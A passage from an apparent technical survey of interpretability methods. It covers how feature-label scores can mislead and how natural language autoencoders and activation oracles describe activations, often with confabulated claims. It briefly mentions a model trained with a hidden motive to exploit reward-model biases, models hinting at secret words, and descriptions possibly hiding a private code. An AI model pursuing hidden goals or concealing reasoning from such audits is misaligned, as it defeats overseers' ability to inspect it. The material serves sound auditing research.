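Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this kind of criticism into a general test of scoring methods. They point out that nearly every method compares two lists, one of the feature's activity on each input and one of whether the label's concept is present there. The methods differ mainly in the formula that compares the lists. A sound formula should give a correct label a lower score once the label is made too narrow or too broad. In the *missing labels test*, they narrowed the label by removing about half of the inputs it covered. In the *extra labels test*, they added random inputs until it covered about twice as many.

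Oikarinen and colleagues required the score to fall for more than 90% of features in both tests. Five of 18 formulas passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1, and two other measures suited to rare events. Correlation fell when extra labels were added for 99.9% of real neurons when the inputs were a fair sample, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling. Oversampling the strongest examples makes the test resemble a pure test of recall, and they attribute Huang's results to this.

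Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on active and inactive texts, or as a related measure called AUC. Both measures failed the extra labels test. For example, if a feature is active in 100 texts out of a million and its label covers those 100 and another 100, half of what the label covers is wrong. But the label's success rate is 100% on the active texts and 99.99% on the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.99995. Testing it on a small balanced sample would not help, because 100 randomly chosen inactive texts would contain one of the mistakes only about 1% of the time. Sparse autoencoders are designed to produce rarely active features, so this problem is typical for them.

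### Random networks and random dictionaries

A label can also be accurate without showing that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took the Pythia family of open language models and replaced their trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the random and the original networks, had a model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest models, the trained networks scored higher. A control that received fresh noise in place of every token scored near chance.

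The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network still passes along information about the current token, and Heap and colleagues found that its features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. "The word *stop*" could be a correct label for such a feature. In the trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A correct label gets a perfect fuzzing score however trivial the feature is, so a high average score is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found anything the network learned to compute.

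Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the directions in its dictionary at random values throughout training, and in another they let them move only slightly from a random start. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, although each figure comes from a single training run. Someone using label scores to judge whether a dictionary had found the network's own units of meaning would have had little reason to reject the random ones.

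### Scores that owe nothing to the label

A judge might score well without reading the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for clues in how researchers build their test items. In the GPT-2 fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their labels, incorrect items had an average of 3.6 marked words and correct items had 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that only counts the marked words and gave it the number used for incorrect items. The rule achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the labels. On 500 new features, a version that inferred the number scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

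Simulation data had similar clues. In Neuronpedia's examples, the strongest activity was usually on the middle token, so predicting 1 there and 0 everywhere else gave an average correlation of 0.73. In OpenAI's files, the first five texts listed for each neuron were those that activated it most. On 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout those five texts and none elsewhere scored 0.227. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160, but GPT-4 had not seen the order of the texts.

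These results do not show that the judges relied on the clues. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items without them, the score of one judge, a Llama model, barely changed. Another judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted correct items 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, but those items may also have been harder. Chen does not claim that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label if a rule that doesn't use the label can score 0.97 on the same items.

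A more direct check is a *shuffled baseline*, in which the tester replaces each label with another feature's label and scores it again. On new texts without the positional clue, a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real labels and 0.013 when given the shuffled ones. For an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. Nearly all of each model's score with the real labels therefore depended on having the right label for each feature. The check takes little enough compute to run every time, but it cannot detect labels that are too broad, because even a broad label usually fits better than one from an unrelated feature.

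Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model writing the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. In simulation scoring on a small Pythia model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. Average scores hardly changed, but the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, in both simulation and detection. Detection was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the work of Paulo and colleagues, but its scores changed even when a label was only paraphrased. Anyone relying on a particular label should score it on several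 independent draws.

### Running the network on its labels

If labels capture what features do, a network should keep working when activity simulated from the labels replaces the features' real activity. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this at EleutherAI in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. They trained a *transcoder* to imitate the sixth layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. This one had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time.

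A language model labelled every feature. Llama 3 8B then read each label together with a passage and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature should be active on the last token. Its ratings were far too high overall, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them, feature by feature, to match the distribution of the true values. For each passage, they kept the 32 highest rescaled ratings, used the transcoder to turn them into an output for the block, and ran the rest of the model from that output. Testing 10,000 passages required 327 million ratings.

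With the transcoder's true activity, the model predicted the next token about as well as an early version trained on 25% of the data. With simulated activity for every feature, it did only as well as a version trained on 10–15%. Deleting the block's output harmed predictions about as much, so a simulator that ignored the labels and rated every feature inactive would have done almost as well. Without the rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. A more accurate rescaling let the rewritten model outperform the model with the block's output deleted, so the labels were not the only source of error.

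Paulo and Belrose mainly blame false positives. Using the labels, the simulator recognised inactive features correctly about 80% of the time, so it wrongly switched on more than 6,000 features in addition to the 32 that should be active. Even if it were right 99% of the time, it would wrongly switch on about 320. The rescaling removes most of the false positives, but it also switches off many features that are active.

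In a companion experiment on Google's Gemma 2 9B, EleutherAI separated the sources of error. The sparse autoencoder had 131,000 features, about 50 of them active at any time. Llama 3.1 8B identified 42% of the active features from their labels, and a model almost nine times larger identified 44%, so a weak simulator does not seem to be the main problem. The labels helped somewhat in predicting when a feature would be active, but hardly at all in predicting how strongly. For features known to be active, the predicted strength had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true strength.

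Label scores were still informative. In the Pythia experiment, features with high detection scores had fewer errors of both kinds, and replacing the best-scoring features first did less damage than replacing features at random. In the Gemma experiment, giving the simulator each label's detection score raised the share of active features it found from 42% to 57%.

But a label that scores well on a balanced test can be much less reliable for predicting which features are active inside the network, where few are active for any given token. Suppose a judge using a label is right about 90% of active texts and 90% of inactive ones. On a test with 100 of each, the judge would pick 100 texts as active and be right about 90 of them. If every label in the Gemma dictionary were this good, the judge would pick 45 of the 50 active features for a given token, along with about 13,000 inactive ones, so only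 about one pick in 300 would be correct. A high-scoring label can therefore help a reader interpret a feature that measurement has shown to be active, but the reader can't infer that a feature is active because a text matches its label.

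## How can an activation be turned into words and back?

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns an activation into a written description, then scores the description by how closely a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Descriptions can't be tested on new text, as labels can, because each one covers only a single activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make an NLA from three copies of the same language model. One copy, the target model, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second becomes the *verbalizer*, which describes each activation in words, and the third becomes the *reconstructor*, which turns the description back into an activation. The reconstructor never receives the passage the target model was processing, so anything it recovers about a particular activation must come from the description.

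### From an activation to a description

A language model first replaces each input token with a list of numbers called an *embedding*. An embedding has as many entries as an activation, so an activation can take its place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues always give the verbalizer the same prompt, which contains a request to describe a vector and one special token where the vector belongs. They replace that token's embedding with the activation and let the model continue the text.

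They scale the activation to length 1, then multiply it by a constant, which in their open models makes it much larger than a normal embedding. They suspect that a large vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it, but they have not studied this carefully. The verbalizer then writes one token at a time, picking each at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so two runs on the same activation usually give different descriptions.

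Each NLA reads a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the target model, and the choice of layer affects what its explanations mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried several layers on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to exploit known biases in the model that scored its answers during training. Explanations from an NLA placed just before the midpoint mentioned these biases in general terms, while those from NLAs placed two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them.

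### From the description back to an activation

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and its activation at the last token is the starting point for the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld explain that this vector is the state of a model reading a description, whereas the target is the state of a model reading the original passage, and the two lie in different regions of the same space. A learned *affine map*, which multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, maps the first region onto the second.

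The error is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The greyhound activation from earlier, (2, 1, 3, 0), becomes (0.53, 0.27, 0.80, 0) when scaled to length 1. Suppose the verbalizer writes "something about dogs" and the reconstructor returns the "dogs" direction alone, (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). The error is

(0.53 − 0.71)² + (0.27 − 0)² + (0.80 − 0.71)² + 0² ≈ 0.11.

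If the verbalizer had written "a dog race" and the reconstructor had returned equal parts of "dogs" and "racing", the error would have been about 0.04.

An error of 0.11 means little without knowing how much activations vary. Researchers therefore report the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation).

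If the reconstructions have an average error of 0.15 and guessing the mean has an average error of 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstructions have an FVE of 1, and reconstructions with the same average error as guessing the mean have an FVE of 0. The formula compares only vectors, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of a description's claims are true.

### Training the two models

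In each training step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch, and both models learn from them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It predicts the original activation from a description, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, because its output consists of separate words, which can't be adjusted slightly to reduce the error. A smaller error gives a higher reward. For their open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a method called GRPO, which compares descriptions of the same activation. In the greyhound example, "something about dogs" has an error of 0.11 and "a dog race" has an error of 0.04, so the average is 0.075. Training makes the second description more likely because its error is below average, and the first less likely. The reward applies to the whole description,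 so a false statement can become more likely just because it appeared alongside a useful one.

The actual reward is the negative logarithm of the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the logarithm because Google's Gemma 3 27B produced a few enormous activations, but scaling everything to length 1 has since removed that problem. In informal experiments, dropping the logarithm slowed training but made the writing noticeably better at the same FVE.

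### Why the text stays readable

Nothing so far requires the description to be in English, let alone true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with unmodified copies of the target model, the verbalizer had never met an activation in place of an embedding, and it wrote nonsense. Some early runs then drifted into garbled text while their FVE rose. (Whether readable text can also hide a private code is a separate question.)

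They solved this with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words. One passage of Korean history stopped partway through a name, at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude listed both the chronicle's formal style and the need to finish the name. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The two models trained together only after this.

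To keep the verbalizer from drifting from this style, the researchers subtract from its reward a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Each description the verbalizer writes contributes the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become since the warm start, and the divergence is the average of these logarithms. A description that has become 20 times more probable contributes ln 20, or about 3. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the penalty a weight of 0.01 when they applied the recipe to the open model Qwen3-8B.

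The penalty favours text that resembles the summaries, whether or not the text is true. Claude's guesses about what a model would attend to also influence what the verbalizer writes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. But joint training can remove some of what the verbalizer learns from the summaries. In an experiment described in the post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, every warm-start summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every description, but joint training removed it completely within 100 iterations. A sentence that appears in every description doesn't help identify the activation, and it takes up space that more informative text could use.

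### How much the text recovers

The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. On Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

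Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts. However, a new version of a model may not need a new NLA. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on one model loses little FVE when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of that model.

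Descriptions may not become more informative as FVE rises, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested them on five tasks with known answers. These included inferring a user's traits, such as gender or occupation, from descriptions of activations in a conversation that contained hints about them. Training improved scores on all five tasks for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86%, so nearly all of its performance came from the warm start. The information still missing from the descriptions may be absent from the layer the activations came from or hard to put into words, or the test may be too noisy to show a larger gain.

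These tasks are useful for comparing NLAs, but a language model given the full conversation would probably do well on all five, so they don't show that an NLA is needed. FVE is also a poor predictor of task performance across target models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks, perhaps because Opus itself differs from the smaller models.

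Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training can make descriptions less useful. In 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B, scores on every test rose sharply during the first 100 iterations. After that, scores on two tests fell even though reconstruction kept improving. One test measured whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem, and the other whether they revealed when a piece of prose was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information does little to help rebuild the activation, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with information that helps more.

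### How often the descriptions are right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the sparse autoencoder features active on the same text and found strong agreement. This mainly supports the broad content of the descriptions, because features tend to represent general concepts, while descriptions make more specific claims. For example, an active "dogs" feature would fit descriptions of a greyhound race and a sheepdog trial equally well. The descriptions' writing quality declined steadily during training, as expected when nothing rewards it directly, while the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat.

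To measure that rate, they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split descriptions from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and check each one against the passage. A thematic claim might state that a passage concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, an entity claim that it names a king called Jungjong, and a detailed claim that it contains a particular quotation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the results as percentages:

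| Type of claim | Supported by the passage |
|---|---|
| Theme | 64% |
| Named entity | 28% |
| Specific detail | 24% |

At these rates, a description with two claims of each type would average about 2.3 supported claims out of six. Most of the unsupported claims were related to the passage, which makes them harder to notice, but others had nothing to do with it. For example, a description for a rhyming couplet about a man and a carrot reported the words "Wearing my white jacket".

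Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes rather than for individual claims. They give more weight to claims that recur across nearby tokens' descriptions, and they found that such claims were more often true. This is sensible advice, but a theme is still unsupported about a third of the time. Recurrence also doesn't provide independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer reads activations from the same passage and can repeat a mistake. These percentages cover only claims about the text, and the error rate for claims about the model's own processing could be higher or lower.

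Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by rewarding accuracy directly. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the passage, four possible continuations and a set of descriptions, had it score each description's accuracy from 1 to 9, and added the score to the verbalizer's reward. Using this reward throughout training made false claims rarer, but mainly by making the text vaguer. For example, one passage announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the NLA trained for accuracy mentioned only a "likely university setting". Adding the reward for just the last 50 iterations worked better, making claims about the text substantially more accurate with only a small increase in vagueness. The scoring instructions excluded claims about the model's inner state because Claude could not check them, so the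 reward did not directly train the verbalizer to be accurate in the claims that auditors most want to trust.

### An independent version

Slava Chalnev independently developed much the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. It also pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor and follows supervised training with GRPO. In the warm start, the verbalizer learned from about 50,000 examples to answer questions about activations and predict the words around them, without using summaries. The later penalty discouraged drift from the original language model rather than from the warm-started one. The reward was *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

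On Qwen3-8B, the rebuilt activations had a similarity of about 0.8 to the originals. That may be less impressive than it sounds, because in the FVE example above, always guessing the average direction would already give a mean similarity of 0.71 if the activations have length 1. But the descriptions clearly carried information. When Chalnev compared each rebuilt activation with 1,000 originals, the closest match was the right one 95.7% of the time.

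They could do this while getting the facts wrong. In a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also asked GPT-5 to answer yes-or-no questions from the descriptions and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the same final-token activations:

| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the news item about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
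| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Positive or negative sentiment? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Which language? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Guessing would score about 50%. Training on text in several languages raised the language score to 78.5%, so part of the failure came from the training data. The descriptions had a different weakness on arithmetic. For sums with two-digit answers, a probe could read the first digit from the activation every time, but none of the 50 descriptions gave the full answer and only about half mentioned the right first digit. A probe is therefore the better choice for someone who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. Descriptions are more useful for suggesting what to look for.

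Chalnev judged most of the outputs to be guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation. A verbalizer that guesses the text can then solve the problem itself, and a reader could not tell its answer from one the target model had already computed.

### Training on known answers

*Activation oracles* answer questions about an activation, but they are not trained to turn the answers back into activations. The approach grew out of *LatentQA*, by Pan and colleagues, which trains a model on activations paired with questions and answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes the questions and the prompts that make the answers known. For example, a prompt might tell the target model to talk like a pirate. The researchers then take activations from the conversation and train the oracle to answer a question about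 the assistant's tone.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded the training data to about a million examples, adding yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one high-end processor. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

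Supervised training rewards correct answers only to questions whose answers the researchers already know. When an oracle answers a new question about a new activation, it doesn't also rebuild the activation, so there is no reconstruction to compare with the original to see how much the answer captured. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made things up when pressed for specifics.

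The question itself can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalizers into oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by 10%. They argue that an unprompted statement is therefore better evidence. When an early Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, its NLA had described the user as Russian well before the reply, although nobody had asked about nationality. An oracle asked whether the model thought the user was Russian might have answered yes because the question made it plausible.

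## Does recovering the activation show that the description is true?

It is natural to argue that it does, because the reconstructor has only the description to work from. If the greyhound passage were described as a soup recipe, the reconstructor would return an activation typical of recipes, the error would be large, and training would make such descriptions rarer. A high reconstruction score should therefore be a sign that the description is true, and longer training should produce fewer false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly suggest that claims which don't reflect the activation should, in theory, contribute little to rebuilding it.

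Descriptions do carry information about the activation, so that part of the argument is correct. Dingeto scored reconstructions on a scale where 0 is the score against an unrelated activation and 1 is perfect. Reconstructions from the descriptions produced by Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. Reconstructions from the original passage scored only 0.27, partly because the reconstructor had trained on descriptions rather than ordinary text.

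But the information need not take the form of true statements. The reconstructor learns from examples which activations each text accompanies. Because training penalises squared error, its best response to a description *z* is the average of all the activations that lead the verbalizer to write *z*:

best reconstruction from *z* = E[*h* | *z*].

This average depends on when the verbalizer writes the text, not on what the text means. If the verbalizer wrote "a horse race" for every greyhound race and for nothing else, the reconstructor would learn to map that phrase to greyhound-race activations, and the false description would score as well as a true one. Experiments are needed to show how far real NLAs behave this way.

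### Training on false descriptions

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner (2026) trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. In the simplest experiment, joint training removed the sentence about destroying Carthage. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its summaries, such as by comparing a list of retailers to Carthage's merchant networks. This was harder to separate from the useful content, but only 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 iterations of joint training, and 0.6% after 200. Joint training can evidently remove material that doesn't help reconstruction, so if false claims didn't help either, it should remove them too.

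For the main experiment, they asked Claude to work out what a model would attend to and then write something related but entirely false. One passage advertised a workshop on *arpilleras*, Latin American textile pictures, and broke off after the word "wheat". Claude wrote that arpilleras came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages and that the workshop required silk, glue, scissors and plastic. Claude still quoted the last word correctly, as it did for almost every passage.

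Zhang and Turner then compared this NLA with one that had started from ordinary summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 split descriptions of 1,000 new passages into claims and scored the truth of each claim from 0 to 1. The percentages below are average scores.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Truth of claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
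| Truth of claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two finished NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one's descriptions were about ten times as truthful as the other's. In the ordinary NLA, truthfulness fell by nearly two thirds while reconstruction improved. The false NLA's descriptions became slightly more truthful, so training for reconstruction may improve truthfulness a little, but far too little to correct an NLA that starts with false descriptions.

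Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. One is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true details. A typical description from these NLAs has three paragraphs, the last of which covers the final token. Earlier work found that deleting this last paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting both of the others hardly affects it. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on last paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The machine translation system that left names and titles untranslated benefited in a similar way, since anything copied exactly survives a round trip however bad the rest of the translation is.

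The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages for Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn that a mention of Portuguese villages points to Latin American crafts. Somers's "tit for tat" similarly survived translation into nonsense because the system that produced the nonsense could also reverse it. Both explanations could be true at once. If the first is right, readers can ignore most of the text and trust the part about the last token, but if the second is right, even the false parts carry information that readers have no way to decode.

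The 0.7% may understate how much truth the false NLA's descriptions contained. In Zhang and Turner's printed sample, the description correctly identifies the passage's last fragment, "exer", but attaches it to false statements about the surrounding text, so a judge could mark the whole claim down. The experiment also tested only one fairly old, small model and used a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made true claims far more often, yet its FVE was only 0.61. Comparisons between different models, passages and judges are rough, but these results give no reason to expect an NLA with a higher FVE to be more truthful. Round-trip scores were at least useful for ranking whole translation systems.

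### Unsupported claims during training

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tracked the truth and usefulness of descriptions separately during training. They retrained NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B, and used a language model as a judge. To check truth, the judge receives the description and the passage up to the point where the activation was taken. It splits the description into single claims and labels each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. For the first two labels, it must quote the evidence from the passage. It skips predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation, since the passage can't confirm or refute them. The main measure is the share of the remaining claims that are contradicted or unsupported.

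In one example, the passage reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The description gives the man's real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his surname as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the description correctly conveys that the passage reveals someone's real name.

Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They combined the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing faults per description, each relative to its level after the warm start, and correlated the result with FVE over training. The correlations were 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes false claims, and Lek and colleagues leave open whether reconstruction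 can improve without false claims increasing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat. If the original argument were right, false claims should have become rarer as reconstruction improved, but they didn't in either study.

Lek and colleagues also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims ranged from 76% for Gemma 3 27B to 93% for Qwen2.5-7B. But given only the description, the judge picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time for every model. Descriptions can therefore be very informative even when most of their checkable claims are unsupported or contradicted.

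### True information that earns no reward

Lek and colleagues also found a reason why the reward can ignore true information. Activations and reconstructions both have length 1, so the squared distance between an activation *h* and a reconstruction *u* is 2 − 2*h*·*u*. If *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the expected error is 2 − 2*μ*·*u*. The best *u* points in the same direction as *μ*, which gives

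lowest possible error = 2 − 2‖*μ*‖,

where ‖*μ*‖ is the length of *μ*.

Now suppose there are four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), so without any description the lowest possible error is 2. The description "horizontal" leaves only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose average is also (0, 0), so the lowest possible error is still 2. The description "right or up" leaves only (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the lowest possible error falls to about 0.59. Both descriptions are true, and they are equally informative because each rules out half the activations, but only the second earns a reward.

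Something similar could happen with text. If a network represented praise and blame as opposite directions, "the passage takes a strong view of the greyhound" would be true and informative but might not help rebuild the activation, because the two possibilities would cancel out. A good translation can also score badly in a round-trip test. In Somers's example, an acceptable Italian sentence about a home page was translated back into poor English. That failure came from the return translation, whereas even the best possible reconstructor could not use "horizontal" to improve its reconstruction.

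Lek and colleagues designed *Flow-NLA* to reward such information. Its reconstructor receives the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and the noise has moved it to (0.55, 0.5). Without a description, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are almost equally plausible originals. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction, the best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), and (−1, 0) is unlikely because it is far from the noisy copy. The best estimate becomes (0.91, 0), and the squared error falls below 0.01.

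Flow-NLA adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels and rewards descriptions that make the total small. A single level would not be enough, because a copy with very little noise already reveals the activation, and with a lot of noise the best guess is again the average. In the example with four activations, "horizontal" then gets a reward of about log 2, which is the value of ruling out half the possibilities.

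The blind spot alone doesn't explain why false claims multiply, because failing to reward some true information is different from rewarding false information. Lek and colleagues therefore treated the effect on confabulation as something to test. This table gives the percentage of checkable claims that were unsupported or contradicted:

| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
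| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus 8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the retrained NLA's for classifying the passage and picking its continuation, though on Qwen and Apertus they were somewhat worse for predicting whether the model would answer or refuse. They had fewer writing faults, but most of their checkable claims were still wrong. Lek and colleagues note that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording, and that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

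Flow-NLA mainly prevented the rise in bad claims that ordinary training causes. Their share stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so many of them probably come from the warm start. The summaries used there contain names and details because their writer saw the passage, but the verbalizer sees only one activation, which may not contain those details. Training it to imitate the summaries would then teach it to supply details of the right kind whether or not it can read them in the activation.

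### Testing one claim at a time

A description could score well because of its true claims, even if its false ones contribute nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction worsened. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, which supports the original argument. But among the false claims, deleting those related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns were too noisy to be a reliable test of single claims, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak verifier.

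This ordering suggests why training doesn't eliminate false claims. If a related falsehood helps the reconstructor more than leaving the claim out, then a verbalizer that can't extract the correct name from an activation will get a higher reward for giving a similar name than for giving none.

Dingeto used a stricter test that replaces a claim with a false alternative and leaves everything else alone. If *r*(*z*) is the reconstruction score of a description *z*, the claim is *grounded* when

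*r*(*z*) − *r*(*z* with the claim reversed) > *τ*,

where *τ* is a small threshold. A grounded claim matters to the reconstruction but may still be false. Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen NLA and found that 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the edits. One language model that Dingeto tried changed only the intended claim in 68% of its edits. Most of its other edits also rewrote nearby text, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. Dingeto used a different model, which got 99% of its edits right.

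The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test misses some real dependence. In a control where Dingeto knew that the activation held a certain topic, comparing reconstructions recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%. This is only a rough estimate because the control worked differently. Repetition could also hide grounding. If a description mentions dogs four times, changing one mention will have little effect.

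A description's general subject affects the reconstruction score much more than any single claim does. Paraphrasing the Qwen descriptions preserved 89% of the score, but masking their content words left only 4%. The flip test therefore resembles the sentence encoder that rated "at least" and "at most" as 93% similar. Both scores depend mostly on the overall topic, so reversing one detail barely changes them, even if that detail is the one a reader cares about.

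The 2026 forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* seems to contradict this. It trained an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B and rewrote 400 descriptions in two ways. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations lowered FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the themes and keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. Yet about 90% of the original specifics had no support in the passage.

The two results are compatible if the specifics jointly indicate the topic. Each false name may suggest the right general area, so changing one leaves the other hints in place, while changing all of them changes the topic. The replacements in the forum post also changed the subject. In one description, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment", which turns a text about geography into one about money. A false name can be a useful hint about the topic, and "Tracy Ellzell" in the earlier example may help simply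 because it is a person's name.

The same post describes an attempt to make the specifics true by adding a reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the passage. Over 800 further steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, and FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. Good reconstruction therefore did not require false names. The original reward had done too little to favor true ones. However, exact matching also rewards a verbalizer for copying words without describing them correctly.

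Dingeto tried instead to train the Qwen verbalizer to make more grounded claims. Two methods raised the training score but didn't improve the flip test results, because the verbalizer had learned to raise the score by merging and rearranging sentences. Picking the most truthful of five descriptions only reduced the share of false claims from 75% to 69%.

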